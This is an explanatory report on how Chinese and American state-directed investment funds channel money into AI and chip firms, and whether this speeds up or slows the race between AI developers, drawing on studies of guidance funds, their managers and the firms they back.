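# Do state-directed investment funds intensify or temper the AI race?

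## What are state-directed funds, and what would it mean to intensify or temper a race?

A state-directed fund is an investment vehicle whose money or mandate comes mainly from a government. Governments use such funds, along with grants, tax breaks and cheap loans, to build up industries they consider important, and artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on are now among their top priorities. China has gone furthest, with government venture funds that invested $912 billion over about a decade, 23 per cent of it in AI-related firms, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy. The United States mostly left this kind of shareholding to private investors, but *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes how the federal government now buys stakes in companies along the AI supply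 chain and takes on part of the risk of building data centres.

Money on this scale could change how companies and countries compete to build advanced AI. Many people who study that competition fear that it tempts developers to cut corners on safety. State money might strengthen or weaken that temptation, depending on what the money buys and what would have happened without it.

### The instruments

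The simplest instrument is the grant. The government pays a firm, usually with conditions, but takes no stake in it. A tax credit lets a firm subtract part of what it spends on an approved purpose from its tax bill. Officials choose who gets a grant, whereas any firm that meets the rules can claim a credit. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductors, as a finite package of grants and tax credits.

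A firm must repay a subsidised loan, but at a lower interest rate than a commercial bank would charge for the same risk. *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (Boullenois, Tian and Gormley, 2024), an analysis from the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that Chinese steelmakers received cheap loans during the glut of 2015 and 2016, and that these loans delayed the closure of surplus plants.

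An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, so it gains if the firm prospers and loses if it fails. Wang reports that Unitree, a Hangzhou maker of humanoid robots, raised nearly a billion yuan from Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund, and private investors.

A guidance fund is a Chinese fund that a government seeds to attract other capital and invest it in sectors the state has chosen. In December 2025, the central government put 100 billion yuan into one such fund and hopes to attract another 900 billion, according to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. A sovereign wealth fund invests public wealth mainly for financial return, and may hold AI shares for the same reason a pension fund does. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) identifies the China Investment Corporation as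 China's sovereign wealth fund.

Through public compute, the state gives researchers or firms free or cheap computing power instead of money. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives American researchers time on machines that few universities could afford.

Governments also combine these. The finance bureau of Weifang, a city in Shandong province, set up a fund for a single maker of car transmissions and supplied 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million yuan in debt so that the company could build a production line. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, quote the bureau's director, who considered the fund a success.

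### How a fund works

Most investment funds, public or private, have the same basic structure. Limited partners supply the money and take the gains or losses. A general partner runs the fund by picking companies, negotiating the price of their shares and monitoring the investments afterwards, normally for a fee and a cut of the profit.

To create a guidance fund, a Chinese government agency sets a fundraising target, contributes part of it from its own budget and seeks other investors for the rest, usually 70 to 80 per cent of the target. The Chinese term for these outside contributions is "social capital", but they are often not private. Luong and colleagues point out that many of the contributors are state-owned enterprises and state-run banks. To attract investors, the agency may forgo interest payments or agree to absorb their losses. The fund's general partner may be a state investment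 company or an independent professional firm.

Lin and Tang (2026) explain in *政府投资基金*, their survey of Chinese government funds, that limited partners commit a sum to a fund and pay it in instalments as the fund invests. The fund can buy shares in companies directly, or act as a fund of funds and put money into sub-funds that buy the shares. In China the parent fund usually supplies no more than 20 to 30 per cent of a sub-fund's money, and the sub-fund's manager must raise the rest elsewhere.

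A fund also has a fixed life, and the manager has to turn its shares back into cash by the end of it. Suppose a fund pays 100 million yuan for a fifth of a chip designer. If the designer lists on a stock exchange five years later at a value of two billion yuan, and the fund still holds its fifth, it can sell for 400 million and pay out its partners. If the designer doesn't list, the fund can sell when a larger company buys the designer, find another investor to take the shares, or make the designer buy them back. Stock-market listings account for nearly 40 per cent of the exits in Lin and Tang's data, which would be a very good record for any venture investor. They suspect that this figure overstates the funds' success, because it leaves out holdings that managers cannot sell or are afraid to sell at a loss.

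A fund's lifespan matters for technology because many technology firms need 12 to 15 years to mature, according to fund managers interviewed for *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025). Li and Ban put the typical horizon of a guidance fund at six or seven years, against 10 to 12 for public funds in Europe and Korea. Wang gives guidance funds a nominal horizon of 15 to 20 years, but adds that by the time the money reaches companies, investors want returns within three to five. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the longest is what the fund promises at the top, and the shorter ones describe how managers and local officials behave further down.

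According to Wang, more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target such as a listing date. Equity on those terms resembles a loan, so whether an investment is called equity or debt does not always show who bears the risk.

### The case for public money and the case against

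The textbook argument for public investment is that companies underinvest in new knowledge because others capture some of its value. For example, a better way of etching chips might cost a company $100 million to develop and be worth $150 million to the economy, but earn the company only $60 million because rivals would copy much of it. Private investors would not fund the work, but a subsidy of a little over $40 million would make it profitable, and the country would still gain overall. Lin and Tang apply the same reasoning to very long-term research. They argue that private funds prefer projects they can sell at a high multiple within a foreseeable period, so fields with large social benefits but slow returns get too little capital.

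Investors also struggle to judge new firms. A founder may know that a technology works but be unable to show this to a bank, which looks for income and collateral. One fund manager told Li and Ban about "three-nos" firms, which have no revenues, no tangible assets and no profits. Even a start-up with early backing can run out of money when it tries to scale up, because its costs rise long before its sales do. Investors call this stage the valley of death. A public investor that can wait for returns may fund the firm through it. The public stake may also reassure private investors enough to join, an effect economists call crowding in.

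Security of supply is a different argument for state investment. A company that buys the cheapest chips abroad does not bear the harm to everyone else if a foreign government cuts off the supply, so it will do less to guard against a cutoff than the country might want. One stated aim of China's guidance funds is to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. This argument bears most directly on international competition, because one government may well see another's precautions as an attempt to get ahead.

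Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that officials will act on it well. Officials rarely get rich from backing a winner, but they may have to account for the public money lost if they back a loser. In China, Boullenois and colleagues find, officials tend to be cautious, treating equity like lending and expecting their principal back, because any loss of state capital can look like corruption. Across 3,141 listed Chinese companies, income from grants and similar support kept rising fast for the 200 largest recipients, while its growth slowed for the rest. Industries labelled strategic in policy documents got no more on average than other industries, with exceptions such as batteries and cars. Firms also have reason to try to influence who gets support. A company that stands to gain ten million from a subsidy can rationally spend almost that much on lobbying for it, which does nothing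 to improve its chips.

Chinese policymakers turned to guidance funds partly to escape such problems. They expected professional managers with their own returns at stake to impose some discipline, but this has worked only in part. In January 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for government funds to curb problems such as local governments poaching companies from their neighbours, incompetent or timid managers, and bureaucrats meddling in investment decisions.

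Additionality is the activity that would not have happened without public money. If a company has already decided to build a data centre when it receives a grant for it, the additionality is zero and the grant only enriches shareholders. Worse, public money can displace private investors who would have funded the project, which is called crowding out. These effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the public money.

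Misallocation means that capital goes to firms that use it less productively than others would. This is different from a lack of additionality. A chip plant that exists only because of a grant and then loses money every year is additional, but it is still a misallocation of capital.

### What makes competition a race

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by being ahead and so is tempted to spend less on safety. The temptation arises if being first brings a large and lasting advantage, such as customers who stay or a military lead, and if safety work slows a developer down. Competing bakeries don't face the same temptation, because neither gains much by opening a week earlier with an untested oven.

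The safety tax is the extra money, compute or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. For example, a developer might spend six weeks and a tenth of its computing budget testing and repairing a model. A developer with a year's lead can do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead knows it might lose its place. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers in this position and finds that a subsidy can raise or lower the danger depending on who receives it, so public money for AI does not necessarily make AI less safe.

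A state-directed fund intensifies the race if it does any of the following:

1. It speeds up the development of more capable AI.
2. It brings rivals closer together or makes them more numerous.
3. It provokes other governments or companies into matching the spending.
4. It shrinks the share of resources that developers spend on safety.

A fund tempers the race if it slows development, widens the leader's margin, reduces the number of competitors, gives others reason to spend less, or raises the share of spending that goes to safety.

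Speed matters because safety research and regulation take time. The safety item refers to a share of spending because a laboratory can spend more on safety while giving it lower priority. If a laboratory's total spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion while its safety spending rises from $10 million to $50 million, it spends five times as much on safety, but safety's share of the total falls from 10% to 5%. The absolute amount still matters somewhat, since some safety work costs about the same regardless of the model's size.

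The same funding decision can easily temper the race in one way and intensify it in another. If a government stops funding five AI companies and puts all the money into one, fewer domestic companies compete, which tempers the race. But the favoured company has more chips and may move faster, and a foreign government may respond by backing a champion of its own. If the government instead spreads the money over fifty start-ups, more companies compete, but perhaps none of them can afford the computing power to reach the frontier. A fund that ties up engineers and chips in hopeless companies wastes money but may slow AI down. It may also set off a price war that leaves every developer unable to afford the extra cost of making its systems safe.

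These effects can't be added up because they have no common unit. People who worry mainly about how fast AI improves will accept a fund that increases the number of slow competitors, but those who worry mainly about close finishes will not.

### Announced, committed and invested money

Reports of state spending on AI mix up several quantities. The target is the size a government hopes a fund will reach, and headlines usually use this number. Committed capital is what investors have promised, paid-in capital is the part they have handed over, and invested capital is what the fund has put into companies.

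According to Wang, China had 2,023 guidance funds at the end of 2024, excluding vehicles for public-private infrastructure projects. Investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan to them, nearly 40% less than their combined target of 10.39 trillion. The 6.44 trillion is the funds' registered capital, some of which investors may not yet have paid in. Luong and colleagues found in their earlier study that much of the money guidance funds did raise was never invested in projects.

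Counts by different researchers are also hard to reconcile. SCCEI reports that $912 billion had been invested by the end of 2023, slightly more than those 6.44 trillion yuan (about $895 billion). Since a fund cannot invest money it never had, either the two counts must cover different sets of funds or the larger one must include reinvested proceeds from early sales.

Invested capital is the right measure of whether a fund speeds up development, because only money that reaches companies can buy chips or pay researchers. The announced target is more relevant to how rival governments respond, because they see it first when deciding their own budgets and may try to match it whether or not the money ever arrives.

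## How does state money reach AI and chip firms in China?

State money in China usually passes through several investors with different goals before it reaches an AI or chip firm. The national venture capital guidance fund is the clearest example because officials have described its design in some detail. The Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, founded the fund, which launched in December 2025.

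### From the treasury to a start-up

National Venture Capital Guidance Fund Co Ltd is at the top of the funding structure. The central government supplied all of its 100 billion yuan, according to *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025). Its chairman, Huo Fupeng, also directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, so the fund has a direct link to China's economic planners. They want the money to reach young companies in fields they consider strategic, such as chips, quantum technology and AI. In *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (Xinhua, 2025), a Finance Ministry official compares the fund to an angel investor, which takes on early risks so that others will be willing to invest.

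The company passes its money to three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, and the southern belt of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. Their managers are CICC Capital, SDIC Unity Capital and Shenzhen Capital Group, all of which have state owners. The managers must raise more money as well as invest it. CICC Capital, for instance, must bring in banks and insurers, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025). China Daily puts each regional fund at more than 50 billion yuan, whereas Wang found registered capital of only 30 to 47 billion. The higher figure is probably the planned size.

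A regional fund can buy shares in companies directly, but the plan relies mostly on a third tier of more than 600 sub-funds. Ouyang explains that no regional fund may be the largest investor in a sub-fund, that the sub-funds may average no more than a billion yuan each, and that at least 70 per cent of their capital must go to seed- and early-stage firms. By July 2026 the Beijing fund had reached preliminary agreements with nine sub-fund managers in Tianjin. National Business Daily's *一周产业基金* (2026) lists both local state investors and private firms such as Northern Light Venture Capital among these managers.

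Suppose one of these sub-funds pays 30 million yuan for a 10% stake in a chip design company. If the regional fund supplied a fifth of the sub-fund's capital, 6 million of that comes from the regional fund. If the central government supplied two-thirds of the regional fund, its share of the deal is 4 million. The other 26 million comes from local governments, state-owned enterprises, financial institutions and private investors. This is how Beijing hopes to turn 100 billion yuan into a trillion, but the target looks hard to reach. Six hundred sub-funds of a billion yuan each would hold only 600 billion. Reaching a trillion would take many more sub-funds or a lot of outside investors buying shares alongside them.

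Officials often take part in choosing the chip designer, although the decision formally belongs to the sub-fund's manager. Wang notes that guidance funds interfere more than most Western limited partners do, with some insisting on approving every decision and some vetoing companies or picking them themselves. Li and Ban cite surveys in which finance departments or state-asset supervisors had the final say in 29 per cent of guidance funds and sat on the investment committee in 25 per cent. Those surveys are older than the national fund, whose officials promise to leave fundraising, investment and exits to professionals.

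A fund manager that looks private may also have state backing. Li and Ban describe a national manufacturing fund from 2019 whose shareholders include the Ministry of Finance and the state tobacco company. That fund owns 29.93 per cent of a sub-fund in Sichuan, whose investments include a semiconductor and LED display firm. A private asset manager runs the sub-fund, but a large holding company owned by the provincial government backs the manager.

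### How twenty years become five

The national fund runs for 20 years, but a start-up at the end of the funding chain may have to show results within three to five years. Most of this shortening happens in the middle of the chain.

Local governments put up much of the money invested alongside the central government's. Wang explains that local officials change posts every three to five years and want results to show before their next review. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026) point out in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* that these officials must also protect local jobs and social stability. A new factory helps with all of this, but a research programme that might produce results in ten years would do so after the official had moved on.

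Many local funds attach a reinvestment requirement to their money. Li and Ban report that sub-funds typically have to invest between 100 and 200 per cent of the parent fund's contribution in the region. If a parent fund puts 100 million yuan into a sub-fund at a ratio of 150 per cent, the sub-fund has to invest 150 million yuan in local firms, even if the best chip designers are in another province. Companies that want the money may also agree to build something in the region, and Wang finds that they often put resources into visible short-term projects at the expense of longer-term ones.

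Local funds typically impose reinvestment requirements, but the national fund does not, according to Xinhua. It is less clear whether the cities that invest alongside it will drop theirs.

The sub-fund's lifespan shortens the horizon further. Older guidance funds typically last seven years. If the manager of such a fund spends the first three years choosing companies, the last one to receive money has four years to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer. The manager has little reason to wait longer, because venture managers commonly earn a fee of 2 per cent and a fifth of the profits, and there are no profits to share until they sell.

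When listings are scarce, managers try to recover their money through redemption clauses, which let them demand a buyback of their shares. Wang reports that in about two-thirds of cases, both the company and the founder personally are liable for the buyback. Funds have pursued founders' own assets, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has made investors even more impatient, because they now risk losing a buyback right if they don't use it within six months of the event that triggers it.

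A founder in this position will probably spend money on whatever brings a stock market listing closer. That can speed up product releases, but it leaves little money for basic research or for safety work that no customer has asked for.

Officials know about the problem. In November 2026, Ren Zhongbao of the NDRC again promised "patient capital", along with loan guarantees, compensation for losses and special insurance, the news agency Cailianshe (2026) reported. Whether the sub-funds deliver on the 20-year promise will depend on how long they can hold shares and whether they drop the buyback clauses.

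### The main funds

The national venture fund joined several older programmes. The largest for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its main backers in 2014 were the Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank.

| Fund | Start | Size in yuan | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion | Chip makers and their suppliers |
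| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion | Chip supply chain |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion | AI, from computing power and data to robots |
| National venture capital guidance fund | July 2025, launched in December | 100 billion from the central government, up to 1 trillion hoped for | Young firms in strategic technologies |

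Adding up these funds' sizes would count some of the money twice, because the National AI fund's capital comes largely or entirely from the Big Fund's third phase. The same double counting happens at lower levels whenever a parent fund's contribution is also included in the size of its sub-funds.

Totals for the whole system also need care, because targets can be reported as commitments. Wang puts committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, counting funds for public-private infrastructure. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reports more than 13 trillion in commitments, about half of it invested. But that figure comes from Li and Ban, who describe it as the funds' combined target and report that confirmed contributions in 2022 came to 6.61 trillion yuan against a target of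 12.84 trillion. The two totals are therefore closer than they look, and the lower one is the better guide to what the funds can spend.

### What the National AI fund has bought

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI fund in January 2025 to invest across the AI supply chain, especially in early-stage companies. A state-backed manager in Shanghai runs it.

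Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference on 19 October 2026 that the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects. Wei did not name them or say how much they had received.

Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) identifies three direct investments by the 60 billion yuan national AI fund that have become public, all in leading model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan. It also joined a round that valued Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, at $35 billion. In September, the video company Kuaishou disclosed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that the fund had paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 per cent of its video-generation business, Kling AI.

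None of these is an early-stage venture in the usual sense. At these valuations the fund also gets a very small stake in each company, about 0.28 per cent in DeepSeek's case. Companies valued this highly would very likely have found the money elsewhere, so it is doubtful that the fund's investment made much difference to them, unless having the state as a shareholder is worth more to them than the money.

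*中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), by 战投观察, a Chinese commentary account that follows state investors, gives a fuller list. It draws on company registrations and press reports to identify about 16 deals, including stakes in the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, the robot maker Deep Robotics and the security company Chaitin. The publicly known amounts total about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 per cent of the fund, after 21 months. Actual spending must be higher, since several deals have no published price. The fund also has a 13-year life, so it has no reason to spend everything in its second year. Still, rival governments heard a figure of 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and AI companies are publicly known to have received less than a tenth of that.

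Two other state investors in the same analysis have invested faster with less money. The China Internet Investment Fund was planned at 100 billion yuan but has collected 30.1 billion, and has backed 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, has a 26-billion-yuan fund with 58 investments, about 43 of them in AI, robotics and quantum technology. It is also a customer or research partner of many of these companies. For a young chip firm, a large first order may well matter as much as the equity.

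### Why the state became the main investor

Ten years ago much of the money for Chinese technology start-ups came from abroad. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital in 2018, but only about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang. Tension with the United States drove many of them out, and in August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. International firms began to split off or shrink their Chinese businesses well before the restrictions took effect in January 2025. The share of Chinese venture fundraising that went to dollar-denominated funds fell from nearly 14 per cent in 2021 to barely 1 per cent in early 2025.

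Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been their largest source of money. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and forced the ride-hailing company DiDi off the New York stock exchange. Other Chinese companies listed there risked delisting under American law because of disputes about audits. Investors bought fewer shares because they were unsure how they would sell them, and in 2024 venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade. That year, 82 per cent of the new money that limited partners put into funds was state-owned.

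This share reflects the collapse in private investment as much as the amount of state funding. It is also harder to argue that state money crowded out private investors after 2021, since so many had left for other reasons.

The state's own move into equity began earlier, in response to new limits on local governments' borrowing and subsidies. In August 2014 China's legislature amended the Budget Law to limit local governments' borrowing and make them bring all their spending into the budget. That December, the State Council told them to stop setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion. They were allowed to buy shares, which let them combine government money with money from other investors. The city of Wuhan announced in 2015 that its industrial development funds should go into equity instead of subsidies, and the finance department of Hunan province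 took a similar position.

Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, test whether the law caused this shift. They assembled records of 415,662 venture investments, about a quarter of them by government funds. They also measured each city's subsidies to industrial firms between 2011 and 2013, relative to the size of its economy. If the law pushed cities into equity, those that had relied most on subsidies should have changed the most.

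The study found that government venture investment followed similar trends in cities with high and low subsidies before the reform. Afterwards, a city with 1 per cent higher subsidy intensity made 0.38 per cent more government venture investments. By that estimate, a city that had subsidised twice as heavily as its neighbour had an extra increase of about 30 per cent. The effect was almost twice as large for deals with a private co-investor as for deals without one, which fits the idea that cities were trying to stretch tight budgets. Private venture investment also grew more in cities with higher subsidies.

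The result holds when Cheng and colleagues control for another national industrial programme and for separate trends in each province. But they compare cities, so their method cannot show how much of the nationwide boom came from the law. Beijing was promoting guidance funds everywhere at the time, and their number rose from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024.

### Fewer cheques, more obligations

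Subsidies declined, but the drop was slow to show up in company accounts. DiPippo and colleagues added up the government grants that 5,377 listed Chinese companies reported. The total rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to a peak of about 240 billion in 2022, then fell to about 182 billion in 2025. Grants peaked earlier as a share of revenue, at 0.46 per cent in 2020, and had dropped to 0.29 per cent by 2025. Industrial and information technology firms saw the largest cuts in 2024. Tax breaks have also fallen since 2022.

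Listed companies produce only about 9 per cent of China's value added, so these figures could miss a shift of subsidies towards smaller firms. DiPippo and colleagues still think an overall decline is likely, because local governments are short of money. Many had relied on income from selling land to property developers, and that income collapsed with the property market after 2020.

Beijing also supports domestic suppliers by influencing what government bodies and state-owned companies buy. Rules that the State Council issued in September 2025 give goods made in China a 20 per cent price advantage in bids for government contracts. If a domestic supplier asks 100 yuan for a component and a foreign one asks 85, the buyer treats the domestic bid as 80 and has to choose it. The buyer pays 15 yuan more, but no subsidy appears in the budget. State-owned companies face similar pressure to try out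 newly developed Chinese equipment, and government offices have to buy computers and software that meet security standards favouring domestic products.

Equity is the other substitute, and DiPippo and colleagues describe the result as an "investor state" that allocates capital more than it spends. They doubt it can avoid the problems of the older system. More than half of local funds in the studies they review used buyback terms. Local funds had to invest in their own areas, which often had no good investments, so several cities would back the same kind of chip plant or electric-car project. The shortage of land revenue also hurt the funds. By 2023, fewer than a third had met their fundraising targets, and local governments had often pledged capital they could not deliver.

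Equity has therefore not replaced subsidies yuan for yuan. The central government can still borrow to finance national funds, while many local funds exist largely on paper. If this continues, a larger share of the money for AI and chips will come from a few national funds, and mayors will make fewer of the decisions.

### Beijing's attempt to rein in local funds

According to DiPippo and colleagues, the State Council's guidelines of January 2025 require provinces to merge overlapping funds and check national data on industrial capacity before they invest. The guidelines are also meant to make fund managers less risk-averse. Supervisors should stop judging a fund by a single failed project or one bad year, and can excuse managers who followed the rules and did due diligence from blame for a loss.

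A year later the NDRC and three ministries added trial measures on where government funds may invest. Their stated aims include preventing look-alike competition and the crowding out of private capital. Each fund must name its target industries when it starts, and these must fit the national catalogue of state-encouraged industries. Funds may not disguise local government debt as investment or speculate in shares. Officials will evaluate every fund's investments each year and circulate the results. A fund that departs from the measures can receive a warning letter, or lose part of its government money and management fees. In March 2026 the State Council announced a list of subsidies that local governments may no longer offer.

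These penalties give Beijing more leverage than its earlier appeals for restraint did. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether capital is going to better companies as a result. They note that previous reforms were also ambitious, but local governments applied them unevenly. They also think closer supervision alone will not remove short horizons, political interference and local investment rules, because these are part of the system's design.

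New local funds have kept appearing. In July 2026, National Business Daily reported that a high-tech zone in Wuhan was launching four parent funds worth 18 billion yuan, including 5 billion each for integrated circuits and "future industries". The much smaller city of Xianyang registered a billion-yuan fund that will concentrate on local firms, partly in semiconductors. Wuhan already has a large electronics industry, so its plans may comply with the new rules. But the rules refer every province to the same national catalogue of industries Beijing favours, so they seem unlikely to stop provinces from all choosing chips.

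## Do government funds choose worse firms than private investors?

On average, government funds in China back AI firms with weaker track records than private investors do, and fund managers with state owners report lower returns. But the firms that government funds back have grown quickly after the investment, and part of the gap in returns is probably because the best private managers prefer to raise money elsewhere.

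### Weaker track records

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 Chinese government funds from 2000 to 2023 in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. The funds put 73 per cent of their money into other funds, so the economists followed the money through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90 per cent of it to firms that make goods or services. At one point they give $912 billion as the funds' total capital, so the figure SCCEI reports as invested may include money the funds had not yet spent.

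The study counted a company as an AI firm if its official business description included a term such as "machine learning", "facial recognition", "big data" or "automation". Of 80 million registered companies, about 1.4 million matched, and government funds had invested in 9,623 of them. Few of these can be developing their own AI models, since a firm would match if it automated warehouses, or if it listed "big data" in its registration without doing any such work.

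The researchers judged how promising a firm looked by counting the AI software products it had produced before its first venture investment. For firms that never raised venture money, they counted output in the third year after founding, when investment typically arrives. Government and private funds both chose firms that had produced more software than those with no venture backing. But firms with private backing had produced three times more software by the time they received investment than firms with government backing. The count doesn't adjust for quality, so a speech-recognition system counts the same as a car-park app.

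Location may explain part of the difference. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds match the distribution of AI firms much more closely, though they favour poorer provinces somewhat. China's restrictions on internal migration stop some founders from moving to the big technology centres, so a local government fund may be the only investor who meets them. But the gap in track records remains when Beraja and colleagues control for location, so government funds also choose differently from private investors in the same places.

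Cheng and colleagues appear to find the opposite. Their records cover every industry through the end of 2024. In them, government funds favoured older firms with more registered capital and made a larger share of their deals in manufacturing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to local officials' caution and short time horizons.

Both findings can be true, because a firm such as a ten-year-old maker of industrial robots may have plenty of capital and very little software. If many government-backed AI firms are like that, a software count makes them look weaker than they are. The two teams also define government investment differently. Cheng and colleagues count a fund as governmental if a state body ultimately holds more than a quarter of it, whereas Beraja and colleagues include firms that receive government money only through other funds.

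### Faster growth afterwards

Firms backed by government funds had increased their software output by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, a faster rate than privately backed firms. Beraja and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the view that corruption or bureaucratic bias wastes the money. But privately backed firms still produced more software in total, and there are several reasons to doubt that the investment caused the growth.

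Percentage growth can overstate the success of firms that start very small. Suppose a government-backed firm grows from two products to 12, while a privately backed firm grows from six to 24. The government-backed firm has grown by 500 per cent and the private one by 300 per cent, but the private one has added 18 products and the government-backed one ten. Some of the comparisons control for a firm's age and earlier output, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

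A fund may also pick firms that would have grown anyway. Firms with a backer from their home region had produced about as much software before the investment as firms with a backer from elsewhere, but significantly more by 2023. This was true of private funds as well. Local managers presumably either know things about a founder that a software count doesn't capture or give their firms more help after investing. If the difference comes from what they know, they chose well, but the money itself may have added nothing.

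Sales to the state might also explain the growth. Chinese governments buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, and Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found in earlier work that government orders for facial recognition stimulated innovation. A city that owns part of a firm has an obvious reason to become its customer, and it would be hard to know whether the firm could have won the city's contracts without giving it a stake.

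Governments don't assign equity at random, so the nearest substitute for a randomised trial is to compare firms that just qualified for support with firms that just missed it, since they should otherwise be alike. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, describe how much the choice of comparison can change the results for Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched grant winners with similar-looking firms and found that the grants raised patenting, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's internal records to compare firms on either side of the cut-off, and found no benefit for survival, patenting or later venture funding. Beraja and colleagues had no cut-off to use, and their method is closer to the matching that produced the favourable Innofund results.

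### Do private investors follow?

Of the 9,623 AI firms with government backing, 4,115 also raised money from private funds, and about 71 per cent of those received the government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors learn something from an official's choice of a particular firm, perhaps that the firm fits the direction of policy.

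The 71 per cent figure covers only firms that received money from both government and private funds. Government money came first in roughly 2,900 of these 4,115 firms, but another 5,508 firms had government money and no private fund by 2023. Private investors had therefore followed government into only about a third of the firms where they could have. Some of the others may still find private backers, since the count includes recent deals.

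It is also unclear whose judgement the private investors were following, because about four-fifths of government deals with AI firms went through other funds. In those deals, a private fund manager may well have chosen the firm.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect, because the 2014 Budget Law pushed the cities that had subsidised most heavily towards equity. A city with 1 per cent higher subsidy intensity before the reform had 0.35 per cent more private venture investments afterwards, an increase almost as large as that in government investments. Private deals with no government partner also rose. The extra private money for young firms was concentrated in cities where government funds already often invested alongside private ones. For more mature firms, the amount of private capital the city started with mattered more.

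But the same reform also removed subsidies. Private investors may have become keener on these cities partly because the firms they backed no longer had to compete with subsidised rivals. Cheng and colleagues also cite Chen and co-authors (2025), who find that government venture capital in China sustains innovation during downturns. Government funding should add the most then, because private investors are pulling back.

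### The managers who refuse

A guidance fund that works through outside managers can only use those who will take its money. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) measures how willing managers are, using a survey of 688 leading fund managers. The survey was run in late 2019 with Zero2IPO, a Chinese company that collects data on venture deals and introduces fund managers to investors. Each manager rated 20 invented profiles of potential investors from 1 to 10. The profiles varied at random in features such as size, location and ties to government. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

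Managers rated investors with government ties 0.11 points lower on average. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to giving up nearly $70 million of investment, based on the extra 0.15 points that managers gave to investors who had already put at least a billion yuan into the market. The dollar figure makes the dislike sound stronger than it was, since 0.11 points is roughly a twentieth of the ratings' standard deviation of about two points.

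The penalty was 0.17 points among private managers, and largest among those with the best results, but close to zero among managers with a state shareholder. Investors with ties to the central government faced a penalty of 0.33 points. There was no penalty for ties to a local government, perhaps because a city can speed up permits and lower taxes. A follow-up survey of 361 of the managers in 2021 identified interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government money.

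Between 2015 and 2019, managers with a state shareholder reported average annual returns of about 23 per cent, against 31 per cent for private managers. The gap widened to about 15 percentage points when Colonnelli and colleagues controlled for size and location. But these returns are self-reported, and many managers supplied no figures. On Zero2IPO's composite score, which also counts fundraising and exits, managers with a state shareholder trailed by only about one point out of 100.

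Government investors paired up with state-owned managers about 60 per cent more often than they would have by chance. Favouritism could help explain this pairing and the lower returns, but Colonnelli and colleagues think that some of the pairing happens because the best private managers don't want government money. Even an honest and competent official would then have to choose from a weaker field.

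Executives in Beijing gave Wei, Ang and Jia a similar account for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. One pointed out that a leading venture firm may manage more than 50 billion yuan, so it has little use for a small government contribution with conditions attached. Less successful managers are more eager to take the money, but they struggle to raise the rest of the fund's capital.

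Other investors prefer fund managers who already have government investors. In a parallel experiment, 312 investors rated profiles of fund managers, and having a government investor raised a manager's score by 0.65 points, more than any other feature did. More than three-quarters of these investors had some state ownership themselves, but the private ones gave similar ratings. A government investor can therefore help a fund attract more money while deterring the managers best able to invest it.

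The experiment predates the collapse in private fundraising. Managers now have fewer alternatives, so those willing to work with government may well be better than they were in 2019.

### Funds that never invest

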